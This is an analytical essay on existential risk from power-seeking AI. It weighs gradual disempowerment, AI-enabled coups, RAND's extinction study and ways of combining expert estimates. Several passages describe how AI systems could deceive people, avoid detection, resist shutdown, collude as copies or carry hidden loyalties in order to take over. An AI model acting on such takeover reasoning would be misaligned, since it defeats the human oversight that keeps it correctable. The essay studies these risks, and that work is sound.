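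*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system setting out to take it. It says that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Most people have money to buy what they want because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, less money will go to workers, and firms will have less reason to produce what people want.

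Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, especially if their own relatives are in it. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have much less to fear from its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government made up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They also expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Competition pushes toward a loss of human control even if nobody is misaligned or malicious, since, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, those who don't put gaining power first will lose influence to those who do.

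Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either would count as disempowerment if it were permanent, but only the absolute kind directly threatens people's survival.

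Economists have some evidence about the early part of this process. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that lowered the share would therefore raise wages. For example, if output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80.

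This is a good reason to doubt that automation will soon make most people poor. They could still lose influence, though, because the workers in the example now receive a much smaller share of what the economy produces. The paper warns of dangers to democracy if workers own little capital. Wages also might not keep rising. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping control.

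Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence about governments. These states live on oil revenue or similar income, so they have less need to tax their citizens and can often ignore the public as long as they keep the army and the elite happy. Political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such tendency.

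Norway is the usual counterexample. It pays its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens, and it was already a democracy when it found the oil. If being a democracy first explains the outcome, established democracies may cope with AI wealth better than the comparison with oil states suggests. But every government so far, including those of the richest oil states, has needed human soldiers and officials, so the historical record may understate the danger.

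Sociologists object for a different reason. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he says he thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also respond to what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expect AI to replace them might organise against it years before it could.

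How much this lowers the probability depends on when the opposition starts. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the workers, so a movement that begins when labour earns 60% of national income has far more leverage than one that begins when it earns 10%. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict instead of a smooth decline, but people might still lose. We could judge their chances better with evidence from economics about bargaining power.

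Part of this argument falls outside Carlsmith's chain of steps. If every AI system does what its owner wants, his fourth step is false, and the risk of losing control anyway adds to his estimate. Slow loss of control falls under his fifth step when the systems people depend on are misaligned. Carlsmith thinks our position would be tenuous if basically all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. Machine learning researchers are best placed to judge how the systems behave, and economists to judge how much growth depends on them.

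But handing decisions to AI isn't enough for disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may still be able to replace the systems, and may still have institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Economists could measure this before it became urgent, for instance by finding out how long a bank or an electricity company could operate without its AI systems, and whether it still employs anyone who remembers how. If most could last only a few hours, we should raise the probability that a loss of control would be permanent.

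### Seizure by people using AI

AI could also disempower nearly everyone while doing exactly what someone wanted. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that anyone who seizes a state has always needed many people to cooperate. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. They describe three dangers. Leaders could staff the state with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people install, and a small group could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

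*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also predicts that automation will reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs, though only in the longer run. This matches Singh and Capozza's findings on ordinary coups. If a coup depends on persuading officers that it will succeed, replacing them with obedient machines removes the main obstacle.

Political science is more relevant to a seizure of power by people than to one by AI systems, because the plotters have familiar human motives. But its statistics could make rich democracies look safer than they are. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, Singh found that poverty and a history of successful coups are among the best predictors of another coup. Both would put the United States near the bottom of any list of countries at risk, yet much of the most capable AI is there. If the United States has avoided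 coups partly because its officers would refuse to take part, its record is a poor guide to what would happen once plotters no longer needed officers.

Carlsmith's 5% does not cover people using AI to seize power. An estimate of disempowerment from every cause has to include that risk, but its probability can't simply be added to the 5%, because the two risks overlap. Plotters who replace their soldiers with AI have to trust it, and if it proves to be misaligned, it will already control their forces.

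### What these fields need from machine learning

Political scientists, economists and security researchers can't assess any of these dangers without some facts about AI that they have no way of discovering for themselves:

- How capable the systems are. Security researchers need to know whether AI finds flaws that the best human hackers miss. Military researchers need to know whether it can plan a whole campaign or only fly a drone.
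- How many copies can run at once. A hundred thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do the work of a million people. The supply of chips limits the number. Carlsmith notes that a factory for making them costs billions of dollars, so a system could hardly build one in secret.
- How quickly the systems act and improve. If their abilities grow slowly, governments may have years between the first serious incident and the most dangerous systems. Carlsmith separates this from the question of whether one developer gets far ahead. Rapid progress by ten evenly matched rivals might leave more checks in place than slower progress by a single leader.
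- Whether the systems coordinate. Copies of the same system may share information far better than any human group. Systems with different objectives could compete with one another, or could cooperate against people.

A mistake about any of these can invalidate an otherwise sound analysis. For example, an economist might show that competition between AI systems would protect their customers, but her conclusion would no longer hold if the systems were copies of one model that recognised one another and colluded.

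### Whether human precedents carry over

Some people who expect AI systems to win easily think this history is irrelevant. Every coup, conquest and strike has been a contest between human beings, whose abilities don't differ very much. Such contests may be no guide to how people would fare against something that could plan as far beyond them as they can plan beyond chimpanzees. Similarly, someone who had studied only fights between groups of chimpanzees would not have predicted that humans would keep chimpanzees in zoos.

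This is a serious objection, but the comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human power also rests on technology and culture that people built up over many generations. And people have at least some control over the AI systems they build, which chimpanzees never had over human evolution.

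A stronger reply is that power depends on resources, physical access and cooperation as well as intelligence. A system that designs a new weapon still needs a factory, materials and time to run experiments, and it has to get them while people are looking for it. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system better than humans can do anything physically possible. A system could cause a trillion dollars of damage without being nearly that capable.

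The economist Henry Thompson argues that precedents can apply even to an AI system that people could not defeat. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent system that cares only about making paperclips and wants zinc that belongs to people. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Write Sₐ for what the system gains by stealing without punishment, Eₐ for what it gains by buying, and −Pₐ for the result of stealing and being punished. Thompson assumes that

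Sₐ > Eₐ > −Pₐ.

The system's choice then depends on whether the threat of punishment is credible. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it. The system can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing the theft, they will put up with it, so the system steals the zinc.

Thompson then considers what happens as people lose their advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the system but can move to a rival system's territory, it will take less from them so that they stay. If they can't leave either, a patient system will still take only part of what they produce, as a sensible dictator would, because people with nothing left produce little to take next year. Even a system with no long-term stake in people might pay in advance for goods that don't yet exist, since it can't steal them. He concludes that the very worst outcome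 requires a short-sighted system that people can neither credibly punish nor escape.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that misaligned AI would destroy everyone, but it does much less to lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth step, because people living under a dictator that takes as much from them as is profitable have already lost control of their future. Thompson also relies on people producing something that the system wants and can't get more efficiently without them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will stop being true, and whether it does is mainly a question for machine learning and robotics.

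The precedents are therefore most useful while AI systems need people to run power stations, guard weapons and make chips. If a trillion-dollar disaster happened in 2030, the systems responsible would still need people for almost everything physical. By 2060 they might not. If such systems arrive early, there is less time for alignment research, but the historical evidence is more relevant and people have more leverage. That is a reason to lower the estimate for the fifth step, considered alone.

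### What would count as correction

The fifth step begins after AI systems have already done very expensive damage, which would serve as a warning. Switching off those systems would not be enough if other developers went on releasing similar ones. Carlsmith thinks an adequate response would probably have to change at least one of the underlying causes: how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, how strong the incentives are to use dangerous ones anyway, and how many people are able to take the risk. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 left all of these largely unchanged.

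More encouragingly, several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning human beings. Carlsmith's discouraging example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Few people stood to make much money from human cloning, whereas the whole world economy relied on fossil fuels. AI agents already earn their makers a great deal of money, so fossil fuels are probably the closer precedent.

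## Whether humanity would die out or lose its future

If nobody corrects those underlying causes and AI systems keep control for good, the next question is whether everyone would die. If people survived, the question would still be whether losing control had been an existential catastrophe, as Carlsmith's sixth step claims. Biologists and climate scientists can help assess whether humanity would go extinct, but they have no special authority on what makes a future worth having.

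### Two probabilities of extinction

The chance that everyone dies depends heavily on whether people can still resist. While they can, they will close borders, develop vaccines, switch off computers and hide. After a permanent loss of control they may be unable to do any of this. An extinction estimate therefore needs two conditional probabilities. Let L mean that humanity loses control for good while people are still alive, and let E mean that AI causes human extinction. Then

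P(E) = P(L) × P(E | L) + P(not L) × P(E | not L).

The second term covers attacks that kill everyone before anyone has given up control. (Carlsmith counts extinction as a form of disempowerment, so L is narrower than his fifth step.)

Suppose a reader gives L a probability of 5%, extinction after L 30%, and extinction without L 0.1%. Her total is 1.5% plus just under 0.1%, or about 1.6%. If biologists then proved that nothing could kill everyone while humanity was still resisting, her total would fall only to 1.5%. If she instead became convinced that AI systems in full control would never cause extinction, it would fall to about 0.1%.

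### The RAND study

The best-known study of how AI could kill everyone, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers a world that can still resist. RAND, an American research organisation, published it in May 2025. The scientist Michael Vermeer, the engineer Emily Lathrop and the mathematician Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They looked for a convincing scenario because a single one would refute the hypothesis. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

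| Route | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People live in too many places |
| Pathogens | Could not rule out extinction | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat | The work would be enormous and hard to hide |

Vermeer says that even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team thought that engineered diseases could in principle kill nearly everyone, but something would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves.

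Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make it uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis. The report adds that AI's role is unclear, so the finding is more a warning about geoengineering than about AI.

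The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Scribner writes that AI would have to get much better than it is now at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

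An AI could kill the last survivors only if it could keep operating after society had collapsed and the power stations had no staff, a requirement that is easy to overlook. This requirement protects people well today, but that depends on the state of robotics. A later paper from RAND warns that combining artificial general intelligence with mobile, dexterous robots could create a "systemic vulnerability". Expertise in robotics could therefore change this part of the estimate more than expertise in virology.

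The first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, is more controversial. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could contribute to human extinction without hostility or explicit intent to harm people. ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) gives the example of a system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether anyone survives. People have wiped out other species in much the same way, for example by clearing forests, usually without wanting the animals there to die.

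RAND's claim still looks right as long as people can resist. They would try to stop anything that was killing them, so only an opponent determined to kill everyone would be likely to succeed. Once nobody can resist, an AI that is merely indifferent to human survival may be enough to cause extinction.

The three routes also don't cover everything. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies not yet developed may well be the greatest direct risk of extinction. If so, even a careful study of known methods can't set an upper limit on the probability of extinction.

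### Species lost to disease

Biologists have records of what disease does to other species. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. But estimating the risk of extinction requires the share of epidemics that end in extinction, which is almost certainly much smaller.

The 3.7% figure may be too low. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, argue that biologists probably underestimate disease as a cause because it often acts alongside more obvious causes and its signs are easy to miss. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, reached a similar conclusion from historical cases.

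Even severe epidemics usually leave survivors. In 2015 a normally harmless bacterium killed 60% of the world's saiga antelopes during unusually warm and humid weather in Kazakhstan. *Pathogens and planetary change* explains that such outbreaks often limit themselves, because as animals become scarce, infected ones die before they can pass the disease on. Disease alone is therefore unlikely to wipe out a species. The main exceptions are small, isolated populations and diseases that persist in the environment. But an epidemic can reduce a species so much that something else wipes it out.

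The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases from Europe killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. But he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

All this evidence comes from diseases that nobody was directing, so it is a good reason to expect survivors after an accident but a weaker one if an intelligent opponent is looking for them. For engineered diseases, specialists rely mostly on judgement, and their judgements differ greatly. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie call the chance of complete extinction extremely low, though they do not rule it out. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, but existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Thorstad, the philosopher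 who criticised the power-seeking theorems, thinks Ord's figure is too high.

New findings in biology could still change estimates of whether humanity would die out. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise the bacteria, a danger few AI researchers could have judged for themselves.

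### How few people could recover

Humanity could go extinct without every person being killed directly, because a surviving group can be too small to last. Conservation biologists use the term "effective population" for roughly the number of individuals who pass on their genes. According to The Conversation, the standards of the International Union for Conservation of Nature hold that 50 effective individuals, or 250 to 500 people in total, are enough to avoid inbreeding. Keeping enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions takes 500 effective individuals, or 2,500 to 5,000 people.

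The anthropologist Cameron Smith is more optimistic, and told Live Science that a few hundred people could probably survive for many centuries. Human ancestors may once have been almost that few. Ashworth, in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, describes a genetic study which estimated that there were as few as 1,300 of them for about 120,000 years, starting around 930,000 years ago. Ashworth adds that the study's conclusions remain open to question.

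Whichever figure is right, it is a tiny fraction of the eight billion people alive now. A catastrophe that killed 99.9999% of them would leave 8,000, more than the strictest of these standards requires. But 8,000 people scattered over six continents in groups of ten would be in a very different position from 8,000 in one valley, because the groups would have to find one another, and after a pandemic they might be afraid to. Demographers would therefore want to know where the survivors were as well as how many.

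ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that uses the history of our genus to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. Early humans never faced an engineered disease or an AI system, so their survival is little evidence that we would survive either. The estimate also leaves out the weaknesses of a civilisation whose cities depend on daily food deliveries.

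### Refuges and nuclear winter

Large, remote islands are among the best places to survive a global catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* names New Zealand and Australia, where the sea moderates the climate and makes it easier to keep people out. Small islands such as Tuvalu are much less safe, because they are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and seldom have economies large enough to support themselves. Even a large island can soon run short of fuel and medicine if it doesn't produce them.

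Nuclear winter would severely test such refuges. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, although another team of modellers expects much less soot and a milder outcome. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that New Zealand's temperatures might fall by up to 5 °C and its crop yields by 8% to 61%. New Zealand normally exports a lot of food, so even a 61% loss would not necessarily starve everyone there.

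*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that people could probably get adequate diets from low-cost foods and existing technology if governments had prepared and responded well. Without preparation, the collapse of farming would cause mass starvation. Climate scientists and nutritionists thus agree with RAND that a nuclear winter would probably leave many survivors, even if it killed most of humanity.

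A hostile AI system, unlike a nuclear winter, might search for survivors in places such as New Zealand. An island that is safe from frost and famine could still be attacked by ships and aircraft. Research on refuges therefore bears mainly on the damage AI might do by accident, or at the start of a conflict in which the AI soon stopped functioning.

Disasters could also combine. The Sociable quotes RAND's observation that a capable opponent would realistically use several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. In one precedent, the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit a planet already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless considers complete human extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

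These findings are good reasons to put the probability of extinction very low while people can still resist, but they don't show how low. Most don't account for an intelligent opponent, and RAND, which included one, gives no probability.

### Extinction after control is lost

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that raises awareness of such dangers, replied that RAND had overlooked the easier way to kill everyone, which is to take control first. People who seize a territory rarely do so by killing everyone in it. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country soon surrendered. An AI system that took control by a similar show of force could kill the whole population later, by any method and over any period. The Observatory points out that past genocides needed no advanced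 technology.

The occupation that followed in the Netherlands supports part of this argument. Control of the country allowed the occupiers to murder about three-quarters of its Jews, which they could hardly have done beforehand. But most of the Dutch population survived, because the occupiers did not set out to kill them.

RAND and the Observatory seem to disagree, but they are estimating different probabilities.

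| | RAND | The Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| What it supposes | People can still resist | Humanity has already lost control |
| What it asks | Could AI cause extinction by nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering? | Could AI cause extinction by any means, given unlimited time? |
| Its answer | Very hard, but not impossible | Yes, if it wanted to |

A reader can accept both answers. The Observatory goes too far in saying that RAND's mistakes invalidate its conclusion, because how people would fare while resisting doesn't depend on what could happen to them after they surrender. Vermeer also goes too far in concluding generally that AI would find it very hard to eliminate everyone, because his team's work supports that only for a world in which humanity has not yet lost.

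Neither side has estimated P(E | L) itself, because both are concerned with what AI could do. Let W mean that the systems in control either want everyone dead or want something that would kill everyone as a side effect. If extinction after L happens only through W, then

P(E | L) = P(W | L) × P(E | W and L).

The Observatory gives good reasons to put P(E | W and L) close to 1, but does little to show that P(W | L) is high. If P(W | L) is 20%, the chance of extinction after a loss of control is at most 20%, however easy it would be to kill everyone.

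Carlsmith points out that an AI system could harm people without hating them, because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. That threat from people should matter less once the system's control is permanent, since they could no longer interfere. Competition for resources could continue. A system pursuing as much energy as possible might cover farmland with power plants, or change the atmosphere to suit its machines, without regard for the people who depended on either.

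On the other hand, a system that ran the whole planet could keep some people alive using very little of its resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. Thompson's reason, that a patient ruler gains more from living subjects than from dead ones, could also apply for as long as people produced something useful.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It describes itself as a low-effort treatment of a very speculative subject, and says that whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely probably shouldn't change what people do. That may be right for somebody deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but it makes a ninefold difference to an extinction estimate.

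Machine learning researchers may have more to offer than biologists on whether people would survive. A biologist can say how hard it is to kill the last isolated community, but that hardly matters if an AI system controls every port and has centuries to act. Survival may then depend on whether the system cares about people even slightly, which depends largely on how training has shaped its objectives. Alignment researchers study this, but they mostly ask whether a system is aligned, not how a misaligned one would treat people it had defeated. Directly relevant evidence would come from experiments on whether some concern for people survives when other parts of alignment training fail.

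The Observatory's point about unlimited time affects how far ahead a forecast should look, as well as the probability it gives. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every century after losing control, its chance of dying out would be 1% in the first century but 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 10,000 years. An estimate that stops at 2100 would miss almost all of that risk. This calculation assumes that the risk per century never changes. If the systems in control had a lasting goal of keeping people alive, the risk might be close to zero in every century.

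### Whether survival without control is a catastrophe

Carlsmith gave his sixth step a probability of 95%, while superforecasters gave it 40%. He later wrote that he was less inclined to defer to them on this step because it strikes him as "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting".

If AI systems governed the world for a million years and everyone had good food, medicine and company, but no say in anything important, two people could agree on every fact about this future and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Better predictions would not settle the disagreement, because one person might think that what matters is how well people's lives go, while the other might think that a species which can never again decide anything for itself has lost most of what made its future valuable.

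Some invented numbers show how this affects an estimate. Both readers make the same forecast of what would happen if humanity were disempowered:

| Outcome of disempowerment | Shared forecast | Catastrophe if only welfare matters? | Catastrophe if self-government is essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| People survive in misery | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| People survive in comfort | 30% | No | Yes |
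| Probability of the sixth step | | 70% | 100% |

With Carlsmith's other credences, the reader who cares only about welfare gets a total of 3.8% and the other reader gets 5.4%, a difference that isn't due to any discovery about AI.

The definition of existential catastrophe allows many such disagreements. Ord, whose definition Carlsmith adapts, says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Someone who thinks AI systems would be moral agents could therefore say that humanity's future was continuing even if no human beings were left.

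What it means to destroy "potential" is also unclear. Ord suggests that one might measure potential by the best future still open to us. Carlsmith objects that a wonderful future might remain open after an AI takeover in the sense that the AI systems could choose to create it, just as he could choose to jump out of a window. Weighting each future by its likelihood raises a different problem. Learning that the universe is smaller than we thought would lower the value we expect from the future, so bad news alone could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this, so forecasters who answer his question have to decide for themselves what counts as destroying potential.

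Another common definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and critics object to the word "desirable". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complain that Bostrom's picture of a good future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and that most people alive today would probably not share it. If Cremer and Kemp are right, experts on existential risk can't assume that everyone shares their view of what would be lost. The objection matters little for extinction, which would rule out a good future by almost anyone's standards.

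### Reasons to think the future might still be good

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes several in which advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. As a protector, AI might save people from nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. This is a factual claim, and it gives some reason to lower the estimate at the sixth step. But the size of those other dangers limits the benefit. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six from all causes and one in ten from misaligned AI alone, which leaves only about 7% for everything else. Removing the other dangers would not make up for a takeover that destroyed most of the future's value, though it might make up for one in which people lost very little.

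AI might carry human knowledge and culture into space after people were gone. Whether this would preserve what matters is again a question of value. Many people would consider a record of human achievements a poor substitute for human lives if no one were left to enjoy it, but a civilisation of happy machines might seem much better.

Carlsmith doubts that very intelligent systems would converge on good objectives. If someone programs a system to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing rather than convince it that it ought to win. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but notes that a system much more powerful than people would gain little from being nice to them. He also notes that intelligent people have committed many atrocities.

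Carlsmith's 95% reflects his concern that humanity should choose knowingly whether to share power with AI systems, and not have this forced on it by systems it built by mistake. It doesn't rest on a belief that people have a right to rule over machines. He thinks that some AI systems may turn out to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and that sharing power with them might eventually be right. Someone who agrees with him could welcome a future in which AI systems hold great power, but call the same distribution of power a catastrophe if the systems had seized it.

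### What remains for other fields to find out

The sixth step still has a factual part, because people can't judge a future until they know what it would be like. Machine learning researchers could help predict what misaligned systems would do with the world. A system that had acquired most human values, but not people's wish to govern themselves, might create a far better future than one that pursued only computing power. Historians and psychologists could describe how people have fared when outsiders provided for them but denied them any control, though no past ruler has been as capable as these systems would be.

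It would also matter whether those systems had experiences. If they felt nothing, a world without people might contain nothing of value. If they could be happy, the loss might be smaller, and if they could suffer, the future might be worse than an empty one. This is a question for philosophers of mind and scientists who study consciousness. Carlsmith thinks we have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern, so for now the question adds uncertainty in both directions.

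The sixth step is the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Almost everyone would count extinction as one, so this probability can't be lower than the probability that everyone dies if humanity is disempowered. Someone who gives the sixth step 40% can't consistently think extinction is more than 40% likely after disempowerment, unless she believes a future without people could be good. But a high probability for the sixth step doesn't imply that extinction is likely. Carlsmith's 95% is compatible with any chance of extinction from zero to 95%.

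## How the steps depend on one another

Carlsmith's chain doesn't give a probability of extinction, so someone who wants one might ask each field to estimate its own step. Machine learning researchers would estimate how likely AI agents are to be misaligned, political scientists how likely humanity is to lose control of them, and biologists how likely everyone is to die. Multiplying the answers gives a composite estimate, meaning one whose factors come from different groups of experts. The result is unreliable if the experts make different assumptions.

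RAND's researchers found that killing everyone would be very hard in a world that can still resist. Suppose a reader turns this finding into a probability of 1% and multiplies it by 5.4%, Carlsmith's figure for permanent disempowerment, to get about 0.05%. Her result would be wrong even if RAND and Carlsmith were both right, because the 1% applies to a world that can still resist, and people who have permanently lost control can't.

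### Three experts and one unknown

In an invented example, AI capability will be either high or low, with equal chance. A machine learning researcher estimates the probability that AI systems try to seize power, a political scientist the probability that governments fail to stop them, and a biologist the probability that nobody survives. Each step has a probability of 0.9 if capability is high and 0.1 if it is low. Once we know the capability, learning that one step has happened doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

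None of the three experts knows how capable AI will be, so each takes the average and answers 0.5. The composite estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

| | High capability | Low capability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All three steps | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.365 |

The true probability of all three is 0.365, almost three times the composite. The multiplication rule gives the same answer if each number supposes the earlier steps:

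P(first) = 0.5

P(second | first) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

P(third | first and second) = 0.365 / 0.41 ≈ 0.89

The later numbers are higher because each earlier step, if it happens, is evidence that capability is high. If AI systems have tried to seize power, the probability of high capability rises from 50% to 90%. If governments have also failed to stop them, it rises to almost 99%. The biologist who answered 0.5 made no mistake about biology, but she was picturing an average AI system instead of one that had already beaten every government.

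Telling her to suppose that the first two steps have happened is not enough, because she would then have to work out what this implies about AI, which isn't her subject. It is better to tell her which capabilities to suppose: whether the systems can design new pathogens, for example, or run a laboratory without human help. The political scientist needs the same sort of description. Each of them can then give one number for high capability and another for low, while machine learning researchers estimate how likely each level is. Writing c for the level of capability, we multiply the steps within each level and then take the weighted average:

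P(all three) = Σ P(c) × P(first | c) × P(second | c) × P(third | c),

where Σ means that we add up the results for every level.

This works only if the steps have nothing in common except capability. Carlsmith, in a reply to critics of his report, suggested several other factors that might affect more than one step, including when AI arrives, how suddenly it improves and how competently civilisation responds. Describing all of these to every expert soon becomes laborious, because three factors with two values each make eight scenarios, and three experts would then have to supply 24 numbers.

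Shared factors can also make a composite estimate too high. For instance, if powerful AI arrives early, there would be less time for alignment research, but people would have more leverage over the systems. Suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, that misalignment has a probability of 0.8 if AI arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, and that permanent loss of control has a probability of 0.2 if AI arrives early and 0.8 if it arrives late. Each averages 0.5 across the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25 for both happening. The true figure is 0.16, because the product is 0.8 × 0.2 in either case.

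### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to estimates like Carlsmith's comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to kill everyone. His *The multiple stage fallacy* describes the fallacy as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and concluding from the small product that the outcome is unlikely.

His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and the product is about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's estimates put his chance of passing the last two at 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

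Yudkowsky thinks several mistakes can produce such a result:

- People use a stage's ordinary probability instead of the one that supposes the earlier stages.
- Even people who know the rule don't change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening. Seeing Trump win four times is much more persuasive than supposing it.
- The list may leave out other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page based on Yudkowsky's post, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had made the sixth.
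- People avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody will go above 80%, then ten stages bring the total below 11%, whatever the subject.

One surprising result doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015. But he argues that a candidate who had already passed four stages would probably have had much better than even chances at the next two, and that Silver's numbers didn't account for this.

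Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the method "doomed" and recommends that nobody use it, as a reply from Jeff Kaufman helps show. Kaufman had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the result a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each probability was already conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of no other way for cryonics to work that was nearly as likely, and that he would like to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

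Kaufman said he had estimated the probability of each step given the earlier steps, but another reader of the exchange pointed out how hard that is. It's easy to overlook what would have made the earlier steps happen. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. A large industry would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people, so many of the later probabilities should change.

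### Soares's objections and Carlsmith's replies

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying these gives roughly 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, regardless of what the steps are. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that the number of steps determined it more than the evidence did.

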